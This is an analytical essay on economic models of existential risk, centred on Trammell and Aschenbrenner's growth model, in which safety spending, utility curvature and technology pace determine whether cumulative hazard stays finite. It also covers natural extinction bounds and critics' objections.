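| 10% | 81% | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 90% | 1% | 17% |
| 100% | 0 | 14% |

A society that spent up to a tenth of its output on safety would struggle to tell these two functions apart, but they have opposite implications for survival. Suppose it spends nothing on safety today, holds consumption at its present level, and puts all future growth into safety. Technology grows at 2% a year, α is 1, and the hazard starts at 0.1% a year. With the first function, the hazard falls by 2% a year forever, so X is 0.05 and S∞ is 95%. With the second, the hazard falls for 35 years to about three quarters of its initial level, returns to its initial level by year 80, and then rises without limit.

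The first function gives this result because η exceeds α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for this reason. They note that if η were no greater than α, survival would require consumption to fall to zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilization. When η is greater than α, a rich enough society can spend 99% of its output on safety and still consume more than people do now, though nobody has observed a society spending close to that share.

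The better measure of safety spending, its amount or its share of output, probably depends on the danger. A telescope that tracks asteroids costs about the same whatever the size of the economy, so the amount matters. If every laboratory needs an inspector and the number of laboratories grows with output, a fixed budget covers a shrinking fraction of them, so the share is the better measure.

### Several hazards at once

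Civilization faces more than one danger. If the hazard rates are h₁, h₂ and so on, the total hazard is their sum, and so is the cumulative hazard:

X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ

S∞ is therefore the product of the survival probabilities for each hazard. Two hazards with totals of 0.05 and 0.1, for example, give an S∞ of 86%. No term in X can be negative, so X is finite only if every term is finite. A single hazard that falls too slowly makes X infinite, however well society handles the others.

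This makes the response to total safety spending hard to judge from early results. Suppose that 90% of today's hazard follows an exponential response with b·s₀ = 1, and the other 10% follows a power law with β = 0.5. A tenfold increase in spending on both cuts the total by 97%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining hazard by only 68%, because almost all of it follows the power law. If growth raises the power-law part with α = 1, no affordable budget can keep X finite, even though 90% of the original hazard followed the exponential response.

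X can also grow without limit because new hazards keep arriving, even if each one has a finite total. Suppose each century brings a new technology whose hazard adds up to just 0.01 over all time. The danger from each technology dies away, but X still grows by 0.01 per century.

### Natural extinction

The hazards considered so far come from human activity. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural diseases threatened people long before anyone spent money on safety. If some of that risk is permanent, the total hazard cannot fall below it, however much is spent.

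Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated a limit on this rate from how long humans have already survived, since there are no human extinctions to count. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt), so a high rate makes long survival unlikely. They divided this chance by the chance under a very low rate of one in 100 million per year, and called the ratio the relative likelihood. The lower the ratio for a given μ, the more secure that μ is as an upper bound.

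| Record of survival | Upper bound at relative likelihood 0.1 | Upper bound at relative likelihood one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Survivorship bias could affect these bounds, since only a species that has lasted long enough to study fossils can do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled the time a species needs to reach that stage. If a species can reach it by chance at any time, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, however unlikely reaching it is, because the few species that do so despite a high extinction rate would mostly do so early and have a short record. The bounds fail if reaching that stage takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years, because then every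 observer sees a long record regardless of the risk. The researchers consider this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa showed modern behavior more than 100,000 years before it spread in Europe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the paper for a natural hazard below 1 in 870,000 a year. The paper derives that bound from the two-million-year record of *Homo*, at the weaker level of relative likelihood. They quote the number correctly but attribute it to data on large natural catastrophes and the typical survival of other mammals, which the paper uses only as cross-checks. At a hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, the genus would have had a 10% chance of lasting as long as it has, so the bound is likely but far from certain. The survival of the genus is also weaker evidence about any one species, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. One of the paper's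 mammal estimates, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is higher than the bound of 1 in 870,000, though well below the bound of 1 in 14,000.

Hazard that spending cannot remove hardly matters for the next few centuries. The present hazard of 0.1% in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is 870 times the upper bound they cite for natural risk. They leave natural risk out of h, but they allow the planner's discount rate to include any that is unavoidable. A planner who may be wiped out by an asteroid before year t gives that year less weight, just as an impatient planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also ignore the possibility that technology reduces natural risk, and they say that including it would only strengthen their argument.

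Leaving out natural hazards is a reasonable way to study human-made risk, but S∞ then describes a civilization that never faces them. Suppose that human-made and natural hazards both stay at one in a million a year. S∞ calculated from human-made hazard alone is zero, yet half of such civilizations would end through natural causes before any human-made catastrophe.

An upper bound on natural risk also can't show that some of that risk is permanent. The method gives the highest likelihood to the lowest rate, so it is compatible with a rate of practically zero. A society able to deflect asteroids could also remove some of any risk that does exist.

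### Infinite and finite horizons

Whether such a low floor matters depends on how far ahead one looks. For example, one civilization might face a hazard of one in a million a year forever, while another faces 1% a year for a century and nothing afterwards, so that its total X is 1.

| Survival to year | One in a million a year, forever | 1% a year for a century, then none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99% | 37% |
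| 10,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 million | 37% | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 37% |
| Forever | 0 | 37% |

The argument for an infinite horizon is that any cutoff is arbitrary. If lives in year 900,000 matter, it is hard to say why lives in year 1,100,000 should not, and nearly all of an unbounded future comes after any cutoff. The philosophers Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite on this point, including Parfit, Ord and William MacAskill, argue for giving the future much more weight than a normal discount rate does. Life expectancy cannot replace S∞ here, because it is infinite whenever S∞ is positive.

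The probability of surviving forever, S∞, is zero under any constant positive hazard, whether life expectancy is a hundred years or a million. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this affects policy. With some preferences, their planner never makes permanent survival possible, so S∞ is zero whether technology advances or stops. But stopping early might leave a very low hazard, while faster growth can lead to a higher one. In that case, acceleration shortens civilization's life expectancy without changing S∞.

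S∞ also depends on whether the floor is exactly zero, which nobody can observe. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that it is zero must put S∞ at 10% or less, however good the safety program is. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is much less sensitive, since a floor of one in a million per year lowers it by only 1%. A long finite horizon therefore seems the better guide for choosing between policies, and the convergence test is more useful for checking whether a policy reduces danger or merely postpones it.

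How long the horizon must be before the ranking changes can be calculated. Counting every year of civilization's existence equally up to a cutoff, the first civilization is better for any cutoff below about 2.5 million years. With a constant discount rate and no cutoff, the second is better only if the rate is below about one in 1.7 million a year. (At the 2% used in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the first future is worth 50 years of present existence and the second 34.)

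Unavoidable natural risk counts toward that discount rate, even for someone with no impatience. If this risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, life expectancy is about 465,000 years for the first civilization and 320,000 for the second. If it is a tenth of that, the second civilization is expected to outlast the first, with a life expectancy of about 3.2 million years compared with 900,000. *Homo*'s two million years of survival are compatible with both rates.

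## Growth models in which a planner chooses safety spending

With a fixed spending path, survival depends on an assumption about how much people will spend on safety. Growth models replace that assumption with a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses safety spending at each date to maximize society's welfare. If the planner's choices keep the cumulative hazard X finite, there is at least some reason to expect the necessary spending, because people would want it.

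Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the approach from environmental economics. In a 1998 model by Nancy Stokey, pollution rises early in development and falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods, an inverted U called a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner asked whether existential risk would follow the same curve, and whether it would fall fast enough for permanent survival. The algebra below comes from the December 2024 version of their paper. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they keep the Kuznets curve but put more weight on finding the rate of technology growth that minimizes risk.

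### The planner's problem

Potential output A, the most that society could consume, grows at a steady rate g. Society consumes a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, so consumption is C = Ax. The hazard rate is

h = h̄ A^α x^η

where h̄ is a constant that sets the scale. Technology raises the hazard if x stays fixed, and the planner can lower the hazard by lowering x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that η exceeds both α and 1. The second condition gives safety diminishing returns.

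The hazard here follows a power law in x, the share of output consumed, not in safety spending, A(1 − x). A 1% increase in safety spending lowers the hazard by about η(1 − x)/x percent. With η = 2, that is 0.2% for a society that spends a tenth of its output on safety, 2% for one that spends half and 18% for one that spends nine tenths. A power law in spending would give the same percentage at every budget, so large safety budgets reduce the hazard much more under this function than the name "power law" suggests.

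The planner maximizes expected welfare,

∫₀^∞ exp(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt

where ρ is the discount rate and u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or log C when γ = 1. Death has a utility of zero, and so does a consumption level of 1. With ρ at 2%, welfare a century from now counts for only 14% as much as welfare today, so the planner need not care much about the distant future.

The utility curvature γ determines whether a 1% increase in consumption is worth more to the rich or to the poor. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C, so a 1% increase is worth C^(1−γ)/100. This value is the same for rich and poor if γ is 1, lower for the rich if γ is above 1, and higher for the rich if γ is below 1.

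### The condition for the best policy

Let v be the value of the future, meaning all the discounted welfare that society can expect from now on if it has survived so far. Now let the planner raise consumption by 1% for a moment, at the expense of safety. People gain C^(1−γ)/100. The hazard rises by η percent, and a catastrophe would destroy v, so the expected loss is ηhv/100. If the gain were larger than the loss, the planner would consume more, and if it were smaller, less. At the best policy they are equal:

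C^(1−γ) = ηhv

The one exception is that the planner spends nothing on safety, and x stays at 1, if the gain is still larger when society consumes everything.

Early on, society is poor, so it values extra consumption highly and has a less valuable future to protect. The planner therefore adopts dangerous technologies as they arrive, and the hazard rises at rate αg. But v also keeps rising, because a more advanced society could choose the same hazard path with more consumption. Eventually the expected loss from catastrophe catches up with the gain from extra consumption. From then on, the planner consumes a shrinking share of output, and the hazard starts to fall if γ is above 1.

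To find how fast it falls, write x as C/A, so that the hazard is h̄A^(α−η)C^η. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(γ − 1), so v approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). With v nearly constant, the condition makes C^(η+γ−1) proportional to A^(η−α). Consumption therefore grows at rate

g(η − α)/(η + γ − 1)

and since h is proportional to C^(1−γ), the hazard falls at γ − 1 times that rate. An exponential decline in time has a finite total, so S∞ is positive.

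When γ = 1, the left side of the condition is 1, and h = 1/(ηv). Consumption grows exponentially, so its logarithm grows linearly, and so does v. The hazard therefore falls like 1/t, with ht approaching ρ/((η − α)g). This is the borderline case, in which the cumulative hazard is still infinite, so catastrophe is certain.

When γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the two sides of the condition can grow together only if h is constant. It settles at

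(1 − γ)(ρ − ρ₀)/(η + γ − 1), where ρ₀ = (η − α)(1 − γ)g/η

Trammell and Aschenbrenner require ρ to exceed ρ₀ here because otherwise there may be no best policy. The table gives the results for α = 1, η = 2, and ρ = g = 2%.

| γ | Value of the future, v | Hazard in the long run | S∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | approaches a ceiling | falls 0.4% a year | positive |
| 1 | grows linearly | approaches 1/t | 0 |
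| 0.5 | grows 0.5% a year | settles at 0.5% a year | 0 |

So when η is above α, permanent survival is possible only if γ exceeds 1, whatever the discount rate. A planner who discounts welfare at 10% a year still has a finite X, although it will be larger. In the γ = 1.5 case, permanently halving ρ would lower the long-run hazard by 43%.

For γ above 1, the argument also works for many other hazard functions and growth paths. The hazard is roughly proportional to C^(1−γ) as long as a 1% rise in consumption always raises the hazard by a percentage within fixed bounds. X is then finite if consumption grows at least as fast as t^k for some k > 1/(γ−1). With γ = 1.5, k must exceed 2. If consumption stops growing, the hazard stops falling, because the planner has no reason to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this can happen under some hazard functions, where the best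 policy restricts consumption so strictly that it stays bounded.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite estimates based on saving, asset prices and labor supply that suggest γ is above 1, and take 1.5 as a central value. But those estimates describe people at current incomes. The convergence result depends on γ at consumption levels hundreds or thousands of times higher, where nobody has observed how much people value a 1% raise.

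### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated the model from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount rate, ρ | 2% |
| Utility curvature, γ | 1.5 |
| Growth of potential output, g | 2% |
| Potential output in year 0 | 2 |
| Exponent on technology, α | 1 |
| Consumption-share exponent, η | 2 |
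| Scale of the hazard, h̄ | 0.00012 |

The first three values come from the macroeconomics literature. Potential output in year 0 is set so that a year of life today is worth four times a year's consumption per person, roughly in line with estimates for the United States. α, η and h̄ were chosen to put today's hazard near 0.1% a year, make it peak around year 100, and make the rise and fall easy to see in a graph. The last two aims have no empirical basis.

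From the present onward, S∞ is about 65%, so X is about 0.43. Solving the equations again with the same parameters shows that only about 0.035 of this comes in the 25 years before the peak, when the hazard climbs to 0.18% a year. The decline after the peak contributes over ten times as much, because the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year. The "time of perils" lasts for centuries in this simulation. The hazard takes about 130 years from now to return to its present level, and half of X is still to come in 160 years.

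S∞ is also sensitive to γ. With everything else unchanged, S∞ is about 21% if γ is 1.1 and about 84% if γ is 2. Both values of γ are within the range economists commonly consider.

In year 75, the loss from a 1% cut in consumption would be more than twice the value of the resulting reduction in risk, so the planner's best policy is to spend nothing on safety. This looks strange, since real societies do spend something. Ord estimated that about $100 million a year was spent specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a large underestimate of safety spending in their sense, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also reduces smaller disasters.

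They trace the problem to the first unit of safety spending, which removes only a limited amount of hazard. If the function is changed so that the first unit is extremely effective, the planner always spends something, and spending and hazard can rise together for decades before the hazard falls. The long-run rates of decline do not change, because they depend on how the function behaves when x is close to zero.

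A century from now, the planner gives up about 60% of potential output for safety, and after 225 years more than 90%. People are still much richer than they are today because potential output has grown so much. In a century they consume nearly three times as much as today, though they could have consumed more than seven times as much without the safety spending.

### Independent safeguards

The power law in x is not derived from a particular mechanism. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a second hazard function from an account of how safeguards work. Each unit of consumption carries a small risk of catastrophe. Society can assign units of a safety good to each unit of consumption as safeguards, which fail independently and with the same probability. A catastrophe happens only if all the safeguards on some unit of consumption fail.

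Society produces A(1 − x) units of the safety good and Ax units of consumption, so the number of safeguards per unit of consumption is (1 − x)/x. The hazard is

h = h̄ A x exp(−λ(1 − x)/x)

where λ (b in the paper) measures how reliable each safeguard is. If each one fails half the time, λ is log 2, or 0.69. The hazard falls exponentially in the ratio of safety to consumption, and it rises in proportion to A when x is fixed, which corresponds to α = 1.

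If each safeguard fails half the time, a society that consumes half its output has one safeguard per unit of consumption, and its hazard is 25% of what it would be with no safety spending. The power law with η = 2 also gives 25%. A society that consumes a tenth of its output has nine safeguards per unit of consumption, and its hazard is about 0.02% of its level without safety spending, compared with 1% under the power law.

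The planner again compares a 1% rise in consumption with the extra risk. Under this function the hazard rises by 1 + λ/x percent, partly because there is more consumption to go wrong and partly because each unit has fewer safeguards. The condition becomes

C^(1−γ) = (1 + λ/x)hv

Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that when γ is above 1, xt approaches λ/(γg) and the hazard eventually falls at rate (γ − 1)g. The table compares the two functions in the long run with α = 1, η = 2, γ = 1.5 and g = 2%.

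| | Power law in the share consumed | Exponential in the ratio of safety to consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | falls 0.4% a year | falls 1% a year |
| Share consumed, x | falls 1.2% a year | falls like 1/t |
| Growth of consumption | 0.8% a year | approaches 2% a year |

Risk falls faster and consumption grows faster when the planner faces the exponential function. At a given level of technology, each further halving of the hazard requires x to fall by a fixed proportion under the power law, but requires a fixed number of extra safeguards under the exponential. If each safeguard fails half the time, the planner adds about one safeguard per unit of consumption every 23 years.

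After a thousand years there would be more than 40 layers of safeguards, each failing independently of the others. If some flaw has even a tiny fixed probability per unit of consumption of defeating every layer at once, the hazard can't fall below a level that rises with consumption. X would then be infinite unless consumption fell toward zero.

### The exponential function when γ is 1 or less

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state their result for the exponential function only for γ above 1. The results for the other two cases are derived here from the condition in their paper.

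When γ = 1, the value of the future can't exceed what society would get by consuming all its output at no risk, and this upper limit grows like gt/ρ. The planner can get close to the limit by letting x fall like λ/(2gt). Safeguards then more than offset growth, and the hazard falls exponentially. This lowers log consumption by only about log t, while log A grows in proportion to t, so v also grows like gt/ρ under the best policy.

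Next, put the hazard function into the condition, which at γ = 1 is

1 = (1 + λ/x)hv

and take logarithms. The factor A contributes gt, the safeguards contribute −λ/x, and everything else grows no faster than log t. The two large terms have to cancel, so λ/x grows like gt, and x falls like λ/(gt). Substituting this and the value of v gives

h ≈ 1/(gt × gt/ρ) = ρ/(gt)²

The hazard falls like 1/t², so its total over time is finite and S∞ is positive. With ρ and g at 2%, the hazard approaches 50/t², with t in years. The reliability of the safeguards, λ, does not affect this long-run hazard, because a planner with worse safeguards uses more of them.

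When γ is below 1, a best policy exists only if ρ exceeds (1 − γ)g, since otherwise expected welfare can be infinite. The planner can't keep x above any fixed level, because the hazard would then grow in proportion to A. As x falls toward zero, the condition pushes the hazard toward zero as well, and consumption grows at a rate approaching g. Discounting that growth gives

v ≈ C^(1−γ)/D, where D = (1 − γ)(ρ − (1 − γ)g)

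Substitute this into the condition, and C^(1−γ) cancels, leaving (1 + λ/x)h ≈ D. The hazard function again requires λ/x to grow like gt, so

h ≈ D/(gt)

This hazard falls like 1/t, so catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ = 0.5 and ρ and g at 2%, the hazard approaches 1/(4t), so only about 16% of surviving civilizations are lost each time t doubles. Under the power law in x, the same planner accepts a constant hazard of 0.5% a year, so half of the surviving civilizations are lost every 139 years.

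Under the exponential function, permanent survival is therefore possible when γ equals 1, not only when it is above 1. The condition sets the hazard equal to C^(1−γ)/(εv), where ε is the percentage by which the hazard rises when consumption rises by 1%. Under the power law in x, ε is always η. Under the exponential, ε grows in proportion to t, because each extra 1% of consumption gives up more and more protection. Dividing by this extra factor of t changes the hazard from 1/t to 1/t² when γ = 1, and from a constant to 1/t when γ is below 1.

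The difference matters because economists very often assume logarithmic utility, which is the γ = 1 case. An earlier model by Jones (2016) has the same threshold of γ ≥ 1, although its risk comes from developing technologies rather than from having them.

### The same planner with hazards that depend on the amount spent

Both functions depend on how output is divided between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not work out what the planner would do under the power-law and exponential responses to safety spending, s, but the method is the same.

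Under the power-law response, the hazard is proportional to A^α s^(−β), and spending is s = A(1 − x). Raising consumption by 1% lowers spending by x/(1 − x) percent, so the condition is

C^(1−γ) = βhv x/(1 − x)

As on the fixed paths, S∞ is zero if β is no greater than α. If β exceeds α and γ = 1, v again grows only linearly. The share of output going to safety, 1 − x, shrinks toward zero, so h is approximately (1 − x)/(βv). If we combine this with the hazard function and ignore slower terms, (1 − x)^(β+1) is proportional to A^(α−β). The safety share and the hazard therefore both fall at rate g(β − α)/(β + 1).

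With α = 1, β = 2 and g = 2%, the hazard falls by 0.67% a year. Spending grows at 1.33% a year, above the 1% that the fixed-path condition βσ > αg requires. The hazard falls at the same rate for γ below 1, and by 1.33% a year at γ = 1.5.

Under the exponential response, the condition gives h = C^(−γ)/(bv). Spending has to grow only linearly, so consumption grows at nearly g. The hazard falls at rate γg if γ is at least 1, and at rate g if γ is below 1. The next table gives the results for steady growth, assuming for γ < 1 that ρ is high enough for a best policy to exist.

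| Hazard depends on | γ < 1 | γ = 1 | γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share consumed, power law with η > α | constant; S∞ = 0 | falls like 1/t; S∞ = 0 | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 |
| Ratio of safety to consumption, exponential | falls like 1/t; S∞ = 0 | falls like 1/t²; S∞ > 0 | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 |
| Amount spent, power law with β > α | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 |
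| Amount spent, exponential | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 | falls exponentially; S∞ > 0 |

The γ threshold disappears when the hazard depends on the amount spent. In the first two rows, the planner can keep the hazard falling only by giving up an ever larger share of output. Whether people are willing to do that depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. In the last two rows, the planner can keep the hazard falling without an ever larger share, so whether survival is possible never depends on γ.

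γ matters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result because of the hazard function they chose. If most future dangers are like laboratories that each need an inspector, the first two rows are the better guide and γ matters a great deal. If they are more like asteroids, the main question is whether β exceeds α.

### Thorstad's objection

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agreed with Thorstad's complaint that writers had rarely defended the time of perils hypothesis. They presented their model as a reason to believe the hypothesis.

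Thorstad had already considered an earlier version of that reason. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he thinks Aschenbrenner's 2020 model is the best argument for the time of perils. He objects that consumption drives existential risk in the model, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Consuming less reduces pollution because factories produce less, but it doesn't remove the knowledge needed to engineer a pathogen. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect these technological risks to fall.

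Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticizing an earlier draft and that they believe the current model is robust to his criticism. They do not explain why, but it may be because technology now raises the hazard directly, through A^α in the hazard function, even if consumption does not change. Lowering x also includes bans and pandemic detection, which could reduce the risk from engineered pathogens.

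This answers the part of the objection about what drives risk, but it is less convincing about why risk should fall. In the model, a society willing to give up enough consumption can push the hazard as low as it likes, and because η is assumed to exceed α, it can do so while technology keeps advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend that assumption mainly by arguing that civilization would otherwise be doomed at any rate of growth. That is a good reason to leave the other case out of a study of growth, but it is not evidence that the other case is false. The model assumes that enough money could contain the most dangerous technologies, so it gives someone who doubts this no reason to believe it.

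Before this model, people who believed in the time of perils had to assume that risk would fall. The model replaces that assumption with two more specific ones, that safety spending remains effective enough and that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. Evidence could bear on both.

### What happens if policy is not optimal

The model also assumes that somebody makes the planner's choices. When Aschenbrenner introduced an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, Carl Shulman objected in the discussion that rivalry can drive dangerous spending however rich people are. Two hostile states may each want a weapon that makes both of them less safe. A planner acting for both would not build the weapon, but no such planner exists, and greater wealth may let both states build more.

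Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even overturn the effect of faster growth on risk. They cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments respond to existential risk far less than they should, even at a conventional discount rate. They claim only that growth speeds up safety to the extent that governments balance the value of extra consumption against the value of extra safety, or eventually will.

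How much a policy failure matters depends on its form. If governments in the simulation acted as if the future were worth only a tenth of its long-run value, the hazard would peak about 90 years from now instead of 25, at 0.67% a year instead of 0.18%, and S∞ would be about 14% instead of 65%. X would still be finite, because a constant undervaluation delays the response and leaves the hazard permanently higher but doesn't change the rate at which it eventually falls.

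A limit on how much consumption people will give up is worse. If governments followed the simulated policy but refused to let consumption fall below a tenth of potential output, they would reach that limit about 210 years from now. The hazard would then start to rise again at 2% a year, and S∞ would be zero. People would be consuming about seven times as much as today by then, so they would be objecting to the share of output given up rather than to hardship.

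2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, told executives that "growth builds its own seatbelts" and that slowing down does not reduce long-run risk. It added that policymakers have to respond rationally, and the model's conclusion depends almost entirely on that condition. If x stays at 1, growth raises the hazard forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explicitly say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing about severe regulation sooner.

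## Models of the pace and direction of technology

The planner in the growth models decides how much output to give up for safety, but technology advances at a fixed rate whatever the planner does. In practice, researchers can work on safety, and governments can try to speed up research or stop it. Whether the cumulative hazard X is finite then depends on which technologies advance and how fast.

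### Researchers in two sectors

Aschenbrenner's 2020 model has one sector that produces consumption goods and another that produces safety goods, such as pollution controls and secure laboratories. In the September 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner writes the hazard rate as

h = h̄ C^ε H^(−β)

where C is total consumption and H is total safety output. Each sector has workers, who make the goods, and scientists, who make the workers more productive. The population grows at rate n.

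Research has diminishing returns. If B is output per worker in a sector and S is the number of scientists there, B grows at a percentage rate proportional to

S^ω / B^D

The exponent ω is at most 1, because scientists may duplicate one another's work. D is positive, because ideas get harder to find as B rises. With a fixed number of scientists, B's percentage growth therefore keeps slowing. For B to grow steadily, S^ω has to grow as fast as B^D, so B grows at rate ψn, where ψ = ω/D. (Aschenbrenner writes this ratio as αλ/(1 − φ).) In the long run, 1% more scientists means ψ percent more output per worker.

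A society that keeps fixed fractions of its people in the safety sector survives only if β exceeds ε. A planner can do better by moving people into safety, which raises H and holds back C at the same time. But there is a limit to this. If nearly everyone works on safety, H grows at rate (1 + ψ)n, partly because there are more people and partly because each produces more. C still has to grow at rate n, or consumption per person would fall toward zero. The hazard then grows at rate

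εn − β(1 + ψ)n

and no other allocation does better in the long run. If ε is at least β(1 + ψ), this rate is zero or positive, and catastrophe is certain.

| Exponents | Fixed fractions | Planner with γ ≤ 1 | Planner with γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε < β | S∞ > 0 | S∞ > 0 | S∞ > 0 |
| ε = β | S∞ = 0 | S∞ = 0 | S∞ > 0 |
| β < ε < β(1 + ψ) | S∞ = 0 | S∞ = 0 | S∞ > 0 |
| ε ≥ β(1 + ψ) | S∞ = 0 | S∞ = 0 | S∞ = 0 |

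When ε lies between β and β(1 + ψ), survival depends on policy. With γ at or below 1, the planner moves people into safety only fast enough to hold the hazard constant. With γ above 1, the hazard eventually falls at rate

(γ − 1)(βψ − (ε − β))n / (γ + ε − 1)

Aschenbrenner's simulation uses ε = 0.4, β = 0.3, γ = 1.5 and n = 1%. With those values the hazard would eventually halve every 250 years if ψ is 2, every 620 years if ψ is 1, and every 2,500 years if ψ is 1/2. If ψ is 1/3 or less, survival is impossible.

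Aschenbrenner cites an economy-wide range for ψ of 1/2 to 2, and thinks recent evidence on research productivity favors the low end. He also infers that ε is probably greater than β. Output and technological risk both seem to have grown many times over in the past century, while the share of output going to safety seems to have risen. If β were at least as large as ε, risk should not have grown. He admits he found no good data on safety spending, so this inference depends on rough impressions of technological risk and the safety share, which nobody has measured.

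If ψ is 1/2, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 are enough to make catastrophe certain. Aschenbrenner considers this a real possibility, and says that halting population growth would help only temporarily, because safety technology would stop growing too. But his equations do not imply that. With a fixed number of scientists, B's percentage growth rate falls, but B still grows like t^(1/D). If society also holds total consumption constant, the hazard falls like t^(−β/D), and X is finite when β exceeds D.

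For example, suppose ω = 1, D = 0.5, β = 0.6 and ε = 2. Then ψ is 2 and β(1 + ψ) is 1.8, so survival is impossible while the population keeps growing. If population and consumption stop growing and safety research continues, the hazard falls like t^(−1.2), and X is finite. At the low end of the range for ψ, Aschenbrenner's pessimistic conclusion mostly still holds. With ω = 1 and ψ = 1/2, D is 2, so the hazard falls too slowly if β is below 0.5.

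### Objections to fixed exponents

Critics object that ε and β may change over time. A more advanced society may be able to build more effective safety technologies than today's, which would raise β. Someone who measured both exponents perfectly today could then wrongly conclude that catastrophe is certain. The opposite error is also possible, if each new generation of dangerous technology is harder to contain than the last.

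The model treats every unit of consumption as equally dangerous, so society can reduce the danger only by consuming less or spending more on safety. A real society could also ban its most dangerous products and have the workers make safer ones, which would lower ε without making people much poorer. This objection matters most when ε is above β(1 + ψ), where society in the model must choose between extinction and destitution.

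Another objection is that the model gives research in both sectors the same ψ, although the limit on survival depends only on ψ in the safety sector. If safety research is harder to divide among many people than other research, its ω is lower, and so is the largest ε that society can survive.

The assumption of endless population growth matters too. If the population is fixed and productivity in both sectors rises at a steady rate g without any research effort, society can hold consumption constant and put all growth into safety. The hazard then falls at nearly rate βg however large ε is, and no combination of exponents makes catastrophe certain. The boundary at β(1 + ψ) therefore depends on assumptions about population and research at least as much as on the danger of the technologies.

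### Counting hazard by technology level

Aschenbrenner also simulated raising population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years. This increased S∞ from 19.3% to 20.8%, even though the hazard was higher for centuries afterwards. In another simulation, the population grew at 2% for 40 years and then not at all for the next 40, which returned it to its original path. This lowered S∞ because the boom temporarily raised the hazard.

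Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain the difference by adding up the hazard over technology levels instead of years. Suppose that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, and that A rises without limit. If technology advances at speed Ȧ when it reaches level A, civilization spends 1/Ȧ years there per unit of technology. The cumulative hazard is therefore

X = ∫ h(A)/Ȧ dA

with the integral running from today's level to infinity. Faster progress does not change h(A), but it reduces the time that civilization spends exposed to it.

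If technology stops at a risky level, civilization spends infinite time there, so X is infinite even if higher levels would have been safe.

A temporary acceleration shortens the time spent at a limited range of technology levels. The hazard accumulated over that range is finite with or without the acceleration, and the rest of the integral doesn't change, so X falls if it was finite and otherwise remains infinite. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress raises today's hazard by 22%, from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year. But it removes ten years of exposure, which lowers X by 0.011 and raises S∞ from about 65% to 65.7%.

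A permanent acceleration changes how much every later level of A adds to the integral, so it can make an infinite X finite. Suppose h = 0.1/A. If A = 1 + t, the hazard is 0.1/(1 + t) and X is infinite. If A = (1 + t)², the hazard is 0.1/(1 + t)², so X is 0.1 and S∞ is about 90%.

But even a permanent acceleration leaves an infinite X infinite if it raises the speed of progress by only a bounded factor. For example, raising steady growth from 2% to 4% doubles Ȧ at every level, which only halves X. To make X finite, the new speed has to exceed the old speed by a factor that grows without limit as the level rises, as it does when the path changes from 1 + t to (1 + t)². If the hazard never falls below some positive floor, no acceleration can make X finite.

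### Safety that improves on its own schedule

The argument for acceleration assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. It fails in the example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner given earlier, in which safety improves whatever technology does:

h = A(1 + t)⁻²

If A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k − 2), and the cumulative hazard X is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1. Raising k from 0.5, the value used earlier, to 0.9 raises X from 2 to 10 and lowers the long-run survival probability S∞ from 14% to about 0.0045%. When k is 1 or more, X is infinite.

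Faster technology still shortens the time spent at each level, but civilization now reaches each level earlier, when safety measures are weaker. With k = 0.5, a society reaches A = 100 after 9,999 years, when the hazard is 0.0001% a year. With faster growth, at k = 0.9, it gets there after about 166 years, when the hazard is 0.36% a year.

Stopping technology (k = 0) is the best choice here among all k ≥ 0. A stays at 1 while safety keeps improving, so X is 1 and S∞ is 37%. Zero growth can be the safe option whenever safety can improve fast enough without growth, contrary to what 2PM told executives, which was that it never is once risk exists.

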